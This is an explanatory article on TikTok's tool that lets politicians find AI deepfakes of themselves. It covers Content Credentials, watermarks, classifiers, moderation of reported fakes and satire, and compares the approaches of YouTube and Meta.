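Honest creators can also mislabel their videos, because it is not obvious how much AI a video must contain before it needs a label. When TikTok was expanding its labels, Fortune (2024) pointed out that viewers who saw an "AI-generated" label could not tell whether software had created the whole video or only edited it. A campaign that used AI to tidy the background of a real speech might reasonably hesitate to give it the same label as an invented speech.

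### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed data in a file that record how the file was made. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), sets the standard. An AI tool that follows the standard writes a short record, for example that it generated the video on a certain date. It then computes a hash, a number that depends on the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. TikTok's software can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the video or the record after signing, the check fails.

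This is good evidence because TikTok does not have to guess. If the pensions video has a valid record from an AI company, TikTok can label it at once, whether or not the uploader admits using AI.

TikTok began automatically labeling AI-generated content that carries Content Credentials in May 2024. ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content* reported that the automatic label would reach all users within weeks, and that TikTok would later attach Content Credentials to its own content so that other platforms could read them after a download. TikTok was the first video platform to adopt the technology, according to the company's statement in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*. TikTok joined the C2PA coalition in 2024 and announced a seat on its steering committee on 10 July 2026, although the headline of The News International's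 *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) suggests that it joined only this summer. The seat gives TikTok a say in how the standard develops but does not oblige other companies' AI tools to attach Content Credentials.

The signature protects the record against forgery but not against removal. In *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, a July conference talk about TikTok's system, Wu calls such data "trivially removable" because re-encoding the file or making a simple edit is enough to remove it. People often do this without meaning to hide anything. For example, somebody who records the pensions video from a phone screen and posts the recording has made a new file without the record.

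Dana Rao of Adobe, one of the companies behind the standard, told Fortune in 2024 that Content Credentials combine the signed data with watermarking and digital fingerprinting. The extra layers can help recover a lost record. For example, software can use a watermark that remains in the picture to look up the original data, and Wu describes TikTok's watermark as this kind of backup. But the method works only if a tool created a record in the first place. A forger who runs a freely available model at home can avoid creating a record, and TikTok cannot treat a missing one as suspicious because many genuine videos have none either.

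### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in a video's picture or sound. To mark the picture, the AI tool changes pixels across the frame too slightly for viewers to notice. Software designed to detect this pattern can look for it later. A screen recording may still contain the signal because it is part of the picture rather than a note attached to the file.

TikTok announced in November 2025 that it would start adding such watermarks within weeks, and it now calls its version VeraDura. According to Wu, the signal can withstand cropping, compression, changes of resolution and being shared on social media, among other things. By July 2026, TikTok was marking millions of items a day and using the marks to recognise its own AI-generated content when users posted it again.

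The detector has to tolerate some damage, and this has a price. To illustrate, suppose a watermark consists of 32 hidden bits, each a 0 or a 1. (TikTok has not published its design, and real systems are more elaborate.) A video without a watermark would produce more or less random bits, and the chance that all 32 agree with the expected pattern is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Compression may flip a few bits in a marked video, though, so the operator might accept up to four errors. The number of bit patterns with at most four errors is

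1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449

and the chance of a false detection rises to 41,449 / 2³², about one in 104,000. Among 20 million unmarked uploads a day, that would mean some 190 false detections. The operator can use a longer pattern to bring the number down again, but it is harder to hide more bits in a small, heavily compressed video.

Adding watermarks to video also takes a lot of computing. Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) explains that most graphics processors built for large AI models have little or no support for compressing and decompressing video, so the obvious hardware was poorly suited to the job. Meta shifted the work towards ordinary processors. TikTok's daily volume suggests that the amount of computing is no longer the main obstacle.

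The larger gap is that TikTok's watermark only goes into content from TikTok's own AI tools, and someone who wants to deceive Italian voters can choose from many others. Other companies may add watermarks, but TikTok would need those companies' detectors to read them. TikTok also wrote in 2025 that only it can read its own watermark. If a forger makes the pensions video with a ByteDance app and posts it on Instagram, Meta can't use VeraDura to identify it.

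TikTok plans to watermark uploads that arrive with Content Credentials, whichever tool made them, which would narrow the gap a little. Suppose another company's generator writes a record into the pensions video. TikTok would read the record at the first upload and add its watermark. If a second user then downloads the video, crops it and posts it again, the record may disappear, but TikTok can still find the watermark and label the copy. This works only if the first uploader leaves the record in place, which a careful forger would not do.

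TikTok can identify AI-generated content with most certainty when it comes from TikTok's own tools, some of which have consent built in. AI Cast, for instance, lets people make clips with digital avatars of their friends, who get a notification and can delete the result. The likeness tool would easily find a clip like that of a politician who had enrolled, but the politician would already know about it.

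### AI classifiers

If a deepfake has no label, Content Credentials or readable watermark, TikTok has to judge it from the picture and sound, using an AI classifier. Developers train the classifier on many genuine and AI-generated videos until it can separate the two. It may learn to detect overly smooth skin, inconsistent shadows, lips out of sync with the words, or statistical patterns in the pixels that viewers can't see. The classifier gives each new video a score, and TikTok chooses a threshold above which it treats the video as AI-generated.

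TikTok confirmed in 2025 that it uses detection models of its own, but it has published no accuracy figures for them. An invented example shows why even a good classifier causes trouble on a large platform. Say that one million of 20 million daily uploads are AI-generated, and that the classifier recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos:

- It correctly flags 900,000 AI-generated videos and misses 100,000.
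- It wrongly flags 190,000 of the 19 million genuine ones.

About 17% of the flagged videos would be genuine. An AI label on real footage would annoy its creator, and a label on a real speech could harm a politician. TikTok therefore has good reason to set a strict threshold for public labels, even though this means missing more fakes.

The likeness tool doesn't need to be so strict. If the classifier wrongly flags a genuine clip of the Italian member, she gets one unnecessary alert and nobody else notices. A separate, lower threshold for videos that match an enrolled face would catch more deepfakes with little harm. This would be a sensible design, but the launch coverage neither confirms nor rules it out.

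A classifier trained to recognize the typical flaws of last year's video generators may fail to detect videos made with a new one. The compression that platforms apply to uploads can also blur the traces that classifiers depend on.

A high score in a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well on TikTok. The test videos may be unaltered output from known generators, whereas a political deepfake may come from an unfamiliar tool and have music and captions added. A detection company that advertises 98% accuracy should be able to say which videos it tested.

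TikTok can use evidence beyond the video itself. In July it announced that it was testing better ways to detect accounts that post only AI-generated spam about sensitive subjects, including politics and current events. A new account that publishes 50 speeches by 50 politicians in a day is easy to recognise as one of these, even if each clip looks real. TikTok also wrote in 2024 or earlier that it acts on alerts from experts and fact-checkers, searches for keywords connected with known fakes, and tries to catch similar versions of misleading clips already spreading elsewhere. Once a fact-checker has exposed the pensions video, TikTok can look for copies of it without needing a classifier to recognise it.

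### How much AI-generated content gets a label?

TikTok has published a running total of the AI-generated videos it has labelled:

| Date | Videos labelled so far | Methods TikTok named |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | over 1.3 billion | creators' labels, detection models, Content Credentials |
| 10 July 2026 | over 3 billion | creators' labels, Content Credentials, invisible watermarks |
| 19 November 2026 | over 5 billion | none in the launch coverage |

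Some launch reports said people had made the five billion videos with TikTok's own AI tools. 新浪网, citing the press release, describes the figure as a count of labelled videos, and Phelippeaux describes it as the number TikTok has identified and categorised since 2023. Their reading fits the earlier totals much better.

TikTok labelled about 7.5 million videos a day between the first two dates and about 15 million a day between the last two. Better detection might explain the rise, but so might a large increase in AI-generated videos. Nobody can work out what share TikTok missed without an estimate of how many AI-generated videos people uploaded in total. Oddly, classifiers are absent from the July list. Perhaps TikTok left them out, but if they contribute little to the total, then most labels go to videos whose makers disclosed the AI or used a tool that did it for them.

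TikTok also stated in the press release that it removed more than 99% of the AI-generated content that broke its rules before any user reported it, according to 新浪网. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it can only cover violations that TikTok knows about. If TikTok removes 1,000 forbidden videos, 990 of them before a report, its rate is 99%. The rate is the same even if another 1,000 stay online because neither the software nor any user recognises them.

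Outsiders could estimate the share of AI-generated videos that TikTok fails to label by posting some of their own and counting how many get a label. Suppose they posted 500 and TikTok labelled 200. If the likeness tool searched only labelled videos, even a perfect face search would find only about 40% of similar deepfakes of an enrolled politician.

### The public checker

Alongside the likeness tool, TikTok launched a free web page called "Identify AI-Generated Content", where people can check whether a file came from TikTok's own AI tools. When TikTok expanded its labels in 2024, Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness had already told ABC News that companies should make it easy to recognise what their own tools had produced.

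The page is part of TikTok's Transparency Center and works in an ordinary browser. Elia (2026), in *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA*, lists accepted formats, including JPG, PNG and WebP images, MP4 and MOV videos, and MP3 sound files. Images can be up to 20 MB, and videos and sound files up to 100 MB. A video that uses one megabyte per second could therefore last 100 seconds, and a more compressed one could be much longer.

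The checker looks for Content Credentials and the VeraDura watermark, and returns a result within seconds. It does not use a classifier to judge whether the picture looks artificial. Kitson explains that it recognises only content from ByteDance's own software, which includes TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the apps Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic. Закон і Бізнес also states that the checker cannot recognise content from other companies' generators.

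Suppose a voter in Bologna doubts the pensions video. She saves the file and uploads it to the checker, which finds no mark. Elia warns that a video without marks is not necessarily authentic. The forger may have used another company's tool, or the marks may have disappeared on the way to her phone.

A hypothetical example shows how little the voter learns from a "not found" result. Suppose that of 100 suspicious videos, 50 are genuine and 50 are deepfakes. Ten of the deepfakes come from ByteDance apps, and eight of those still have a readable mark. The checker finds those eight and returns "not found" for the other 92, of which 50 are genuine and 42 are fake. The voter should put the chance of a fake at 50% before the check and at 42/92, or about 46%, after a "not found" result.

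A positive answer is much stronger evidence, but it shows less than many users will assume. Hutchinson quotes TikTok as saying that the page shows whether its AI features "generated or edited" the file, so a real speech with an AI-made background could get the same result as an invented one. An opponent could screenshot that result and use it to cast doubt on something the Italian member really said. Elia also notes that AI-generated content need not be false, and gives historical reconstructions and educational videos as examples.

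It is also unclear how the checker treats uploads made with other companies' tools that TikTok watermarked because they carried Content Credentials. If it reported them as ByteDance's own, a positive result would not prove that a ByteDance app was involved. The checker also accepts sound files, but it is unclear what it can detect in them, because Wu describes a watermark in pixels and an MP3 has no pixels. For a voter who hears a suspicious recording of the member's voice, "not found" is therefore even weaker evidence that the recording is real.

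Google has opened a detector for its own watermark, SynthID, and Elia's article links to the detector. A voter could try both pages, and any others that AI companies offer, and still learn nothing about a deepfake made with a tool that leaves no mark.

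## What happens after a deepfake is reported?

When the Italian member reports the fabricated pensions speech, TikTok's safety staff check it against the Community Guidelines, which cover everything people post on the platform. Under the rule on AI-generated content, the staff have to ask whether the video misleads people about something of public importance or harms somebody. Her lack of consent is not enough by itself to break the rule.

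### What TikTok bans and what it allows with a label

TikTok's current guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, the date announced in the previous version, *Community Guidelines* (2026). TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated content and bans AI-generated content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals", even if it is labelled, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The September update seems to have left this rule unchanged, because ConductAtlas found the same wording in the August 2025 guidelines.

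According to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), face swaps, cloned voices and clips in which AI changes someone's words need a label. Colour correction, make-up filters, generic text-to-speech and AI-written scripts do not. Removing an object or a background needs a label only if the change could mislead viewers.

TikTok also requires labels on clips edited without AI to make a person appear to say something they didn't. The likeness tool is unlikely to find these clips, so if a forger cuts up the member's real speech with ordinary editing software, she will probably get no alert. She can still report the clip once someone shows it to her.

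TikTok has long allowed more AI-generated content about public figures than about private people. *Integrity and Authenticity* (TikTok, 2023) banned AI depictions of real private people but allowed some of public figures, meaning adults with a significant public role, such as politicians and celebrities. A fake video could show a celebrity doing a popular dance, but not endorsing a product or a candidate. TikTok (2024) let private adults consent to the use of their likeness, and banned fake scenes of public figures being bullied as well as fake endorsements.

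TikTok removed the explicit wording about endorsements when it rewrote its guidelines in 2025. BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes* raised the possibility that TikTok was making room for AI advertisements that celebrities had approved. TikTok may instead have wanted a shorter text. Creators had asked it for simpler language, according to VietNamNet's *TikTok rolls out new global rules on content safety and control*.

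Dropping the words probably makes little difference to political endorsements. A fake video in which the member backs a rival's candidate for mayor misleads voters about a matter of public importance, so the general ban covers it. A fake endorsement of a frying pan is harder to classify. If it is a paid advertisement, *Misleading and false content*, part of TikTok's advertising rules, explicitly forbids it. If it is an ordinary post, moderators have to decide whether it harms her or is a scam.

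The current one-sentence rule also treats public and private people alike. This matters for politicians' families, whom the tool does not search for unless they qualify and enrol themselves. Under the 2024 text, a candidate's husband could object to any AI likeness made without his permission, and TikTok banned likenesses of children outright. The current rule protects family members only against content that misleads or harms.

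### Five possible outcomes

A politician who reports a deepfake usually wants TikTok to remove the post, but TikTok can also take a milder step or do nothing. TikTok's American business describes these options most fully in its April 2026 filing in California, which covers moderation in the second half of 2025.

| Outcome | What happens to the post | What happens to the person who posted it |
|---|---|---|
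| Removal | Nobody can watch it on TikTok | Gets a notice with the reason and a strike, and can appeal |
| Exclusion from recommendations | It stays up, but TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed and may make it harder to find in search | Can appeal, but sees the reason only with analytics switched on |
| Label or warning | It stays up with a notice | Usually nothing |
| Action against the account | A ban takes down the whole account | Gets a warning, or loses some features or the account |
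| No action | It stays up unchanged | Nothing |

The For You feed is the stream of recommended videos that most people see when they open the app. A post outside it can still reach the uploader's followers and anyone with the link.

Strikes count towards a permanent ban and expire after 90 days. TikTok can also ban an account for deceptive impersonation, which helps a politician more than removing one video because the impersonator also loses the account's followers. ChannelX reports that TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, though most of those presumably had nothing to do with politicians.

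### Three invented posts

Suppose that two days before the vote, an unlabelled video shows the Italian member announcing that she has withdrawn from the election. This is the easiest case, because the video misleads voters about who is standing and her campaign can disprove it in one telephone call. TikTok should remove it, and would have to even if the uploader had labelled it.

But a journalist might post the same footage with the word "FAKE" across it. According to TikTok, its guidelines until September 2025 made exceptions for counterspeech, education and satire, among others. The next version still had a section on public interest exceptions. The journalist's post should therefore stay up. The likeness tool might flag both videos because they contain the same fabricated face, and a hurried assistant could report both.

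The second post is a musical in which the member and the finance minister, in powdered wigs, sing a duet about the retirement age. Nobody will mistake it for news. The comedian probably still has to label it, because it puts real people's faces on other bodies, and TikTok may add the label if the comedian forgets. Otherwise the post should stay up, since ConductAtlas' copy of the 2025 guidelines allows critical commentary about political figures up to the point of "severe harm". A sexual version of the duet might not be allowed.

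The third post is a satirical speech that the satirist has labelled as AI-generated. In it, the member stands at a lectern and announces, in a calm and realistic voice, that the state will pay pensions in lottery tickets. Many viewers laugh, and some believe it, perhaps because they never look below the caption, where the label is.

Moderators could reasonably remove this video because the speech concerns public policy and misleads some people. They could also reasonably treat it as satire and leave it alone, or keep it up with a warning and exclude it from the For You feed, an option TikTok's older rules expressly allowed for satire. TikTok advised creators to make the context clear with captions, a voice-over or stickers. Adding a laughing audience lowers the risk of removal, but the joke may depend on the speech appearing serious.

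This case gets worse if someone records the speech from a screen, crops out the satirist's name and posts the copy as news. The copy should be removed even if the original should not. But removing the copy could also lead TikTok's search for similar posts back to the original, and a moderator would then have to notice how the two differ.

### Who decides, and how quickly?

TikTok's software checks every post before it goes up. In the California filing, the company says that of the content its automated systems removed in 2024, more than 96% was removed before anyone saw it. But TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear violations such as nudity. A video of a politician talking at a lectern shows no clear violation, so the pensions video would probably pass.

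When users report a post, TikTok uses software for the obvious cases and people for new or complicated ones. Specialist moderators handle possible misinformation and decide whether a claim is accurate, false or impossible to verify, according to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*. They first check a database of claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and send new or borderline claims to outside fact-checkers.

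Fact-checking should work well for a fake withdrawal. It works less well for the lottery speech, because a fact-checker can confirm that the member never gave the speech but can't decide whether TikTok should tolerate the joke.

Outside fact-checking also takes time, and TikTok has published no review times for the tool. Under the 2023 rules, TikTok kept posts out of the For You feed while fact-checkers examined them. If it still does this, and if reports from the tool trigger the restriction, the pensions video would lose most of its new viewers before anyone reached a decision. TikTok also sends videos that become popular to moderators for another look, so a fake that nobody reports may get a human review once it has spread.

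The member can follow her report in the app. If TikTok removes the video, the uploader can appeal and a moderator will reconsider the decision. European law also gives uploaders the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. If TikTok leaves the video up but stops recommending it, the uploader may never find out, and a satirist could easily blame the drop in views on the joke, because TikTok shows the restriction in an analytics menu that users have to switch on.

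All this depends on having enough moderators. In 2025, TikTok expected to cut both moderation jobs and locations, according to AFP's launch report on CP24. TikTok argues that software spares its moderators routine and distressing work, freeing them for cases that need judgement. The filing offers some support for this, since moderators removed 60% fewer shocking and graphic videos over the course of 2024 as software took on more of them. TikTok has also begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and related models that pick out the factual claims in a video for a moderator to assess.

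Most reports from the likeness tool need judgement, though. To assess the lottery speech, a moderator should understand Italian, know what the government has proposed and recognise the satirist. Saving time on nudity helps only if TikTok keeps enough people who can make these judgements. TikTok mentions "thousands" of safety professionals and more than 70 languages in the filing, but it is hard to tell from this how many could review Italian political videos on a weekend night.

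Reports would also come in bursts. If a careful review took ten minutes, 500 reports on the eve of an election would occupy more than ten moderators for a full eight-hour shift. It is not known whether the job cuts have slowed such reviews. TikTok could answer that by publishing its median review time for each language before and after the cuts.

### Could politicians use the tool against satire?

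A tool that finds deepfakes of a politician will also find AI satire of her. Before the tool existed, a minister who disliked such satire had to come across it. Now TikTok lists it for her office, with a way to report it. A press officer could report every unflattering clip on the list with little effort, hoping that some moderators would remove a borderline joke to be safe.

A mistaken removal harms a satirist even when an appeal succeeds, because the news that made the joke funny may be a week old by then. A satirist who already has two strikes may also decide that a third sketch about the same minister isn't worth the risk. TikTok promises not to reveal who reported a post, which protects ordinary people from retaliation but also prevents the satirist from showing that a minister's office was behind the complaints.

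TikTok says a report does not guarantee removal, and its rules allow for criticism of politicians (YouTube also takes parody and satire into account). A minister could already report posts, and the tool only makes them easier to find. At least in the United States, TikTok's terms also forbid unfounded reports, so the company could in principle act against a minister's office that filed hundreds of them.

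This reply is sound under the written rules, but much depends on how moderators treat consent, which hardly any satirists ask for. If moderators treated missing consent as a violation in itself, they would have to remove nearly all AI satire of enrolled politicians. TikTok's advertising rules do forbid misusing a public figure's likeness without permission. For ordinary posts, the published ban is based on deception and harm, and satirists' protection depends on moderators following that standard.

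Published refusal rates would help to show who is right. If politicians reported 1,000 posts during a campaign and TikTok refused to act on 300, the critics could no longer claim that politicians get whatever they ask for. But the other 700 might include 200 harmless parodies, so outsiders would also need to examine a random sample of the removed posts. Finding two parodies among 100 removals would make TikTok's reply look strong, while finding 30 would give the critics a serious case. The share of satirists who win their appeals would also be useful, although many will not bother to appeal.

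The totals that TikTok already publishes are too broad to reveal a few hundred wrongly removed sketches. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives about 112 million removals in the EU in the second half of 2025, or roughly 600,000 a day, across videos, livestreams, advertisements and other content. TikTok could add a table of likeness reports by outcome to its reports under the EU's code on disinformation, the most recent of which is *Report March 2026* (2026).

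### How many deepfakes would come down?

Each step between upload and removal misses some deepfakes, and these losses compound. The example below starts with 100 deepfakes of enrolled politicians, all of which break TikTok's rules. Its percentages are invented because TikTok has not published the real figures.

| Step | Share that gets through | Deepfakes left |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok recognises the video as AI-made | 60% | 60 |
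| The face search matches it to the politician | 90% | 54 |
| The politician reports it | 80% | about 43 |
| TikTok removes it | 75% | about 32 |

Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.324. About 32 of the 100 therefore come down, even though each step succeeds more often than it fails.

Improving the weakest step, recognising deepfakes as AI-made, would help most. If TikTok recognised every one and nothing else changed, 54 would come down. The total would be only 36 with a perfect face search, about 41 with perfect reporting, and about 43 with perfect decisions by moderators. A campaign can influence only the reporting step, by opening its alerts.

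The real total could be higher, because viewers and fact-checkers also report deepfakes, and TikTok can search for copies once it has removed one. It could be lower if moderators miss the same videos that the AI classifier misses.

But counting videos can mislead, because a few of them usually get most of the views. Suppose two of the 100 deepfakes would each get a million views if TikTok left them up, and the other 98 would get 1,000 each, for a total of 2,098,000. If TikTok immediately removed 32 of the small ones, it would prevent 32,000 views, or 1.5% of the total. If it removed only the two big ones, after half their views, it would prevent a million, or 48%, but this result would look far worse in a transparency report that counts videos.

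Timing matters just as much for a single video. Say the fake withdrawal appears at eight in the evening and would get 500,000 views if left up. The member's assistant opens the alert at seven the next morning, and TikTok removes the video at noon, after 400,000 views. The removal counts as a success, but four fifths of the potential audience has already seen the fake, and some of them may have voted.

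TikTok could prevent more of those views by removing a matched video from the For You feed as soon as the tool sends the alert, and restoring it if the politician or a moderator finds nothing wrong. If it had done so after 20,000 views, most of the remaining audience would never have come across the video. But false matches, the politician's own AI-made clips and the comedian's duet would also lose their first evening's viewers while they waited for review.

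## How do YouTube's and Meta's tools differ?

YouTube's likeness detection closely resembles TikTok's. People enrol, review their matches and ask for removal. Meta's facial recognition for public figures is narrower. It looks for scams that use their faces, and Meta itself decides what to take down. The Italian member might therefore get an alert about the pensions video on YouTube but not about a copy on Instagram.

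### How YouTube opened its tool to all adults

YouTube announced its likeness detection tool in December 2024 with the talent agency CAA, according to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*. It tested the tool with well-known creators such as MrBeast, and on 21 October 2025 began opening it to the YouTube Partner Program, whose members earn money from their videos. Small (2026), in *YouTube’s New Tool Lets Politicians Hunt Down AI Deepfakes of Themselves*, puts the program's membership at four million creators.

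The pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists followed on 10 March 2026. YouTube did not disclose the pilot's size or the countries involved. When Axios asked whether President Trump had access, the company declined to answer.

Entertainers and their agencies joined in April. Çıtak (2026) reported in *YouTube expands AI likeness detection to all adult users* that in May YouTube began extending the tool to all users over 18. This made the political pilot much less important, because a candidate for a regional council no longer needs an invitation or a large following, though she must own or manage a YouTube channel. TikTok, by contrast, still reserves its tool for public figures and certain creators.

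YouTube calls the tool experimental and does not offer it in some countries, which its help page does not list. The tool is probably available in France. The broadcaster France Télévisions agreed in April to adopt it for its presenters, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026).

### What YouTube collects and searches

YouTube computes a face template from the selfie video that people submit with their identity document and from images of them in their channel's videos, which show the face from more angles.

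The identity check can take up to five days, and the software searches each new upload only once. Suppose the Italian member applies on the Monday before a Sunday vote and YouTube confirms her enrolment on Friday. The tool will probably never show her a deepfake uploaded on Wednesday, because the software searched it before she was enrolled. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026*, a vendor's guide for creators, warns that most people enrol only after the first fake turns up. They then have to report that one by hand.

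To find enrolled people, the software has to examine every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube says that it immediately discards the data on faces that match nobody enrolled, and that the tool cannot identify those people.

YouTube's search seems broader than TikTok's, whose sign-up screens in July mentioned only AI-generated content. YouTube looks for enrolled people's faces in all new videos and aims to show them only the altered or generated ones, but it warns that real footage may get through. That gives them more to review, and it may also mean they see some deepfakes that a stricter check for AI would have missed.

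YouTube keeps a person's selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after they last signed in. Each sign-in restarts that period, so an active user's data are kept until they turn the tool off or delete their account. YouTube then deletes the data, but information from the identity document stays in their Google payments profile until they remove it there.

YouTube also asks people who enrol whether it may use their templates to improve its detection software, and they can refuse by leaving a checkbox empty. Privacy advocates worry that the tool could make it normal to hand biometric data to large technology companies, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026). The checkbox only partly addresses this concern, because anyone who uses the tool must still give YouTube a face scan.

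### Reviewing a match on YouTube

Matches appear in a list that the enrolled person can filter by the video's views or the channel's subscribers. A press office with 200 matches and little time could start with the few with large audiences. No such filter appears in the descriptions of TikTok's tool.

Staff can do this work without the politician's password. The owner of a YouTube channel can give an assistant the role of editor, and editors may review matches and request removals for anyone enrolled through the channel. For each match, there are three choices:

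- **Request removal.** This starts a privacy complaint, which YouTube's staff then assess.
- **Claim copyright.** This is for videos that reuse the person's own material, for example when a forger has taken a speech from the member's channel and altered her lips.
- **Archive the match.** The video stays online but leaves the review list. The member could do this with her own campaign's AI-made clips, and she can still file a complaint later if she changes her mind.

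Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, staff assessing a complaint about an AI likeness consider whether the content is altered or synthetic, whether it is realistic, whether viewers can tell who the person is, and whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI. They also weigh parody, satire and other public interest value, and whether a public figure appears in a sensitive situation, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or a candidate.

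A fake endorsement of a rival's candidate would fit these criteria very well. The musical duet about the retirement age should stay up, because nobody would find it realistic. The calm speech about paying pensions in lottery tickets is as hard a case for YouTube as for TikTok, because it is both realistic and satirical.

YouTube treats an AI copy of someone's face or voice as a possible privacy violation if that person did not give permission, while TikTok considers whether the content misleads people about something important or harms somebody. If someone posted a realistic AI video of the Italian member cooking risotto, with no joke or political message, she might persuade YouTube to remove it as an unauthorised copy of her. She would have a weaker case on TikTok if the uploader had labelled it as AI-generated.

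YouTube may give the uploader time to remove or edit the video before its staff review the complaint. This delay is reasonable when somebody has carelessly filmed a neighbour's address, but it could be harmful on the night before a vote. Techlicious also points out that people must file a separate request for each copy of a deepfake and that YouTube gives no clear timeline. If 30 channels posted the pensions video and each request took three minutes, the member's assistant would spend an hour and a half on the forms alone.

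A fake channel in the member's name falls under another rule, YouTube's *Impersonation policy*, which covers using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness so that a channel appears to be theirs or to have their approval.

### Claims that block a video

YouTube's complaints system now includes "likeness claims", which can block a video for all viewers. In August 2026, the company announced that it would show them in the same menu as copyright claims and add four grounds for disputing them. The uploader can argue that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that it is real footage, or that the person does not appear in it.

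Labelling a YouTube video as AI-generated does not protect it from a claim, according to PPC Land, because the label does not give the uploader permission to use somebody's face. Setting the video to private does not prevent a claim either. A claim brings no strike against the channel, whereas TikTok gives strikes when it removes a post, so a satirist who loses a dispute risks less on YouTube.

It is unclear whether a YouTube employee watches the video before a claim blocks it. If not, a comedian could lose the audience for a topical sketch and have to dispute the claim afterwards. YouTube has not published how long it takes to review disputes or how many uploaders win them.

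YouTube tells uploaders who filed a claim against them, whereas TikTok promises claimants confidentiality. If a minister's press office used claims to remove satire, the satirists could prove it on YouTube but not on TikTok. However, YouTube also promises in its privacy guidelines not to give uploaders the name of a person who complains, and it is not obvious how its two rules fit together.

This system responds to a gap in American law. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) explained that the United States has a federal framework for copyright but none for likenesses. YouTube supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness and require platforms to act quickly on removal requests. Critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the bill would remove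 protections for legitimate satire and parody.

### Has YouTube added voices?

YouTube has started to detect imitated singing voices, but there is no confirmation that it has launched the speaking-voice detection it promised for 2026. In spring 2026, its tool covered only faces. In September, Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube was adding voice as an extra signal to make its matches more accurate. On 5 October, Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that speaking-voice detection would arrive later in the year.

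On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out the tool for singers. Diab (2026), who heads YouTube's business with record companies, explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that it searches for AI-generated content that imitates a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the content up. Flynn (2026) adds in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists cannot yet earn money from these matches, although Content ID has long let rights holders do so with copied recordings.

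The singing tool will not help a politician whose voice somebody has cloned for a fake telephone call. The planned search for speaking voices may not help much either, because it will still miss voice-only forgeries if YouTube uses it only to confirm matches from the face search. The politician can report such a recording manually, because YouTube's privacy guidelines cover imitated voices, but she has to learn that it exists first.

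### How many removals has YouTube's tool led to?

YouTube has given no totals for matches, requests or removals. The best available evidence is its statement to Axios in March 2026 that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the past year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, described most of what creators found as "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

The small number of removal requests from creators is a poor guide to what politicians will find. A creator who depends on attention may welcome a fan's AI-made clip as free publicity. A finance minister gains little from a fake speech, even a friendly one, and has opponents with a motive to make hostile ones. The small number of requests could also mean that the tool missed harmful videos, or that creators had stopped checking a list full of harmless ones. YouTube could narrow down the explanation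 by publishing how many matches people reviewed and what share they wanted removed, separately for politicians and creators.

### Meta searches for scams

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses facial recognition against scammers who use celebrities' faces. Two common scams are "celeb-bait" ads, in which a celebrity appears to recommend something, such as an investment scheme, and fake celebrity pages or profiles.

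Meta's software computes face templates from photographs of public figures and compares them with faces in content that Meta already suspects is a scam. If a face matches, Meta checks whether the image is being misused and, if so, removes the content. Meta deletes the templates of any other people's faces in the content after the comparison.

For a politician, Meta's check differs from TikTok's tool in two major ways. It isn't limited to AI-generated content, so it can catch an advertisement that puts a real photograph of the Italian member beside an invented quotation about cryptocurrency. TikTok's tool probably wouldn't flag that advertisement. But Meta's check covers only scams. The fabricated pensions speech doesn't ask viewers for money and isn't presented as coming from the member's own account, so the check doesn't cover it.

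Meta also doesn't describe a list of matches for the public figure to review. This leaves her less to do, and Meta can remove a scam without waiting for her. But she can't correct mistakes she doesn't see, and she may not learn that scammers are using her face until a victim contacts her.

It is unclear whether Meta needs a public figure's agreement before it uses her photographs in this way. Its general explanation of the system doesn't mention a choice for public figures or different rules for the EU, and refers public figures to a separate help article. In *TikTok проти дейпфейків*, a Ukrainian report on TikTok's July test, Кратюк states that TikTok, unlike Meta, acts only with creators' agreement. Кратюк may be referring to Meta's feature for making AI images from Instagram photos, which Meta withdrew in July, so the statement is weak evidence about the scam search.

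Meta's explanation does not mention searching for AI-generated likenesses outside scams. A deepfake in a suspected scam advertisement should still match, because the software compares faces regardless of how the image was made.

### The three systems compared

| | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enrol | Politicians, other public figures, verified creators, accounts with many followers | Adults who own or manage a channel; entertainers even without one | Unknown; the search covers public figures |
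| Consent | Opt-in | Opt-in | Unknown, including for the EU |
| Face or voice | Face; voice unconfirmed | Face; singing voices from December 2026; speaking voices planned | Face |
| What the software searches | AI-generated content, probably only new uploads | Each new upload, once | Suspected scam advertisements, pages and profiles |
| Who reviews a match first | The enrolled person | The enrolled person or channel staff | Meta |
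| Who decides on removal | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
| Published results | None | "Relatively few" videos flagged for removal; no totals | Unknown |

It is unknown whether X, formerly Twitter, offers public figures a similar tool. The platform faced a backlash in January 2026 over deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, according to Citizen Digital's *AI Watch*. Until X describes such a tool, a campaign should plan to search there by hand.

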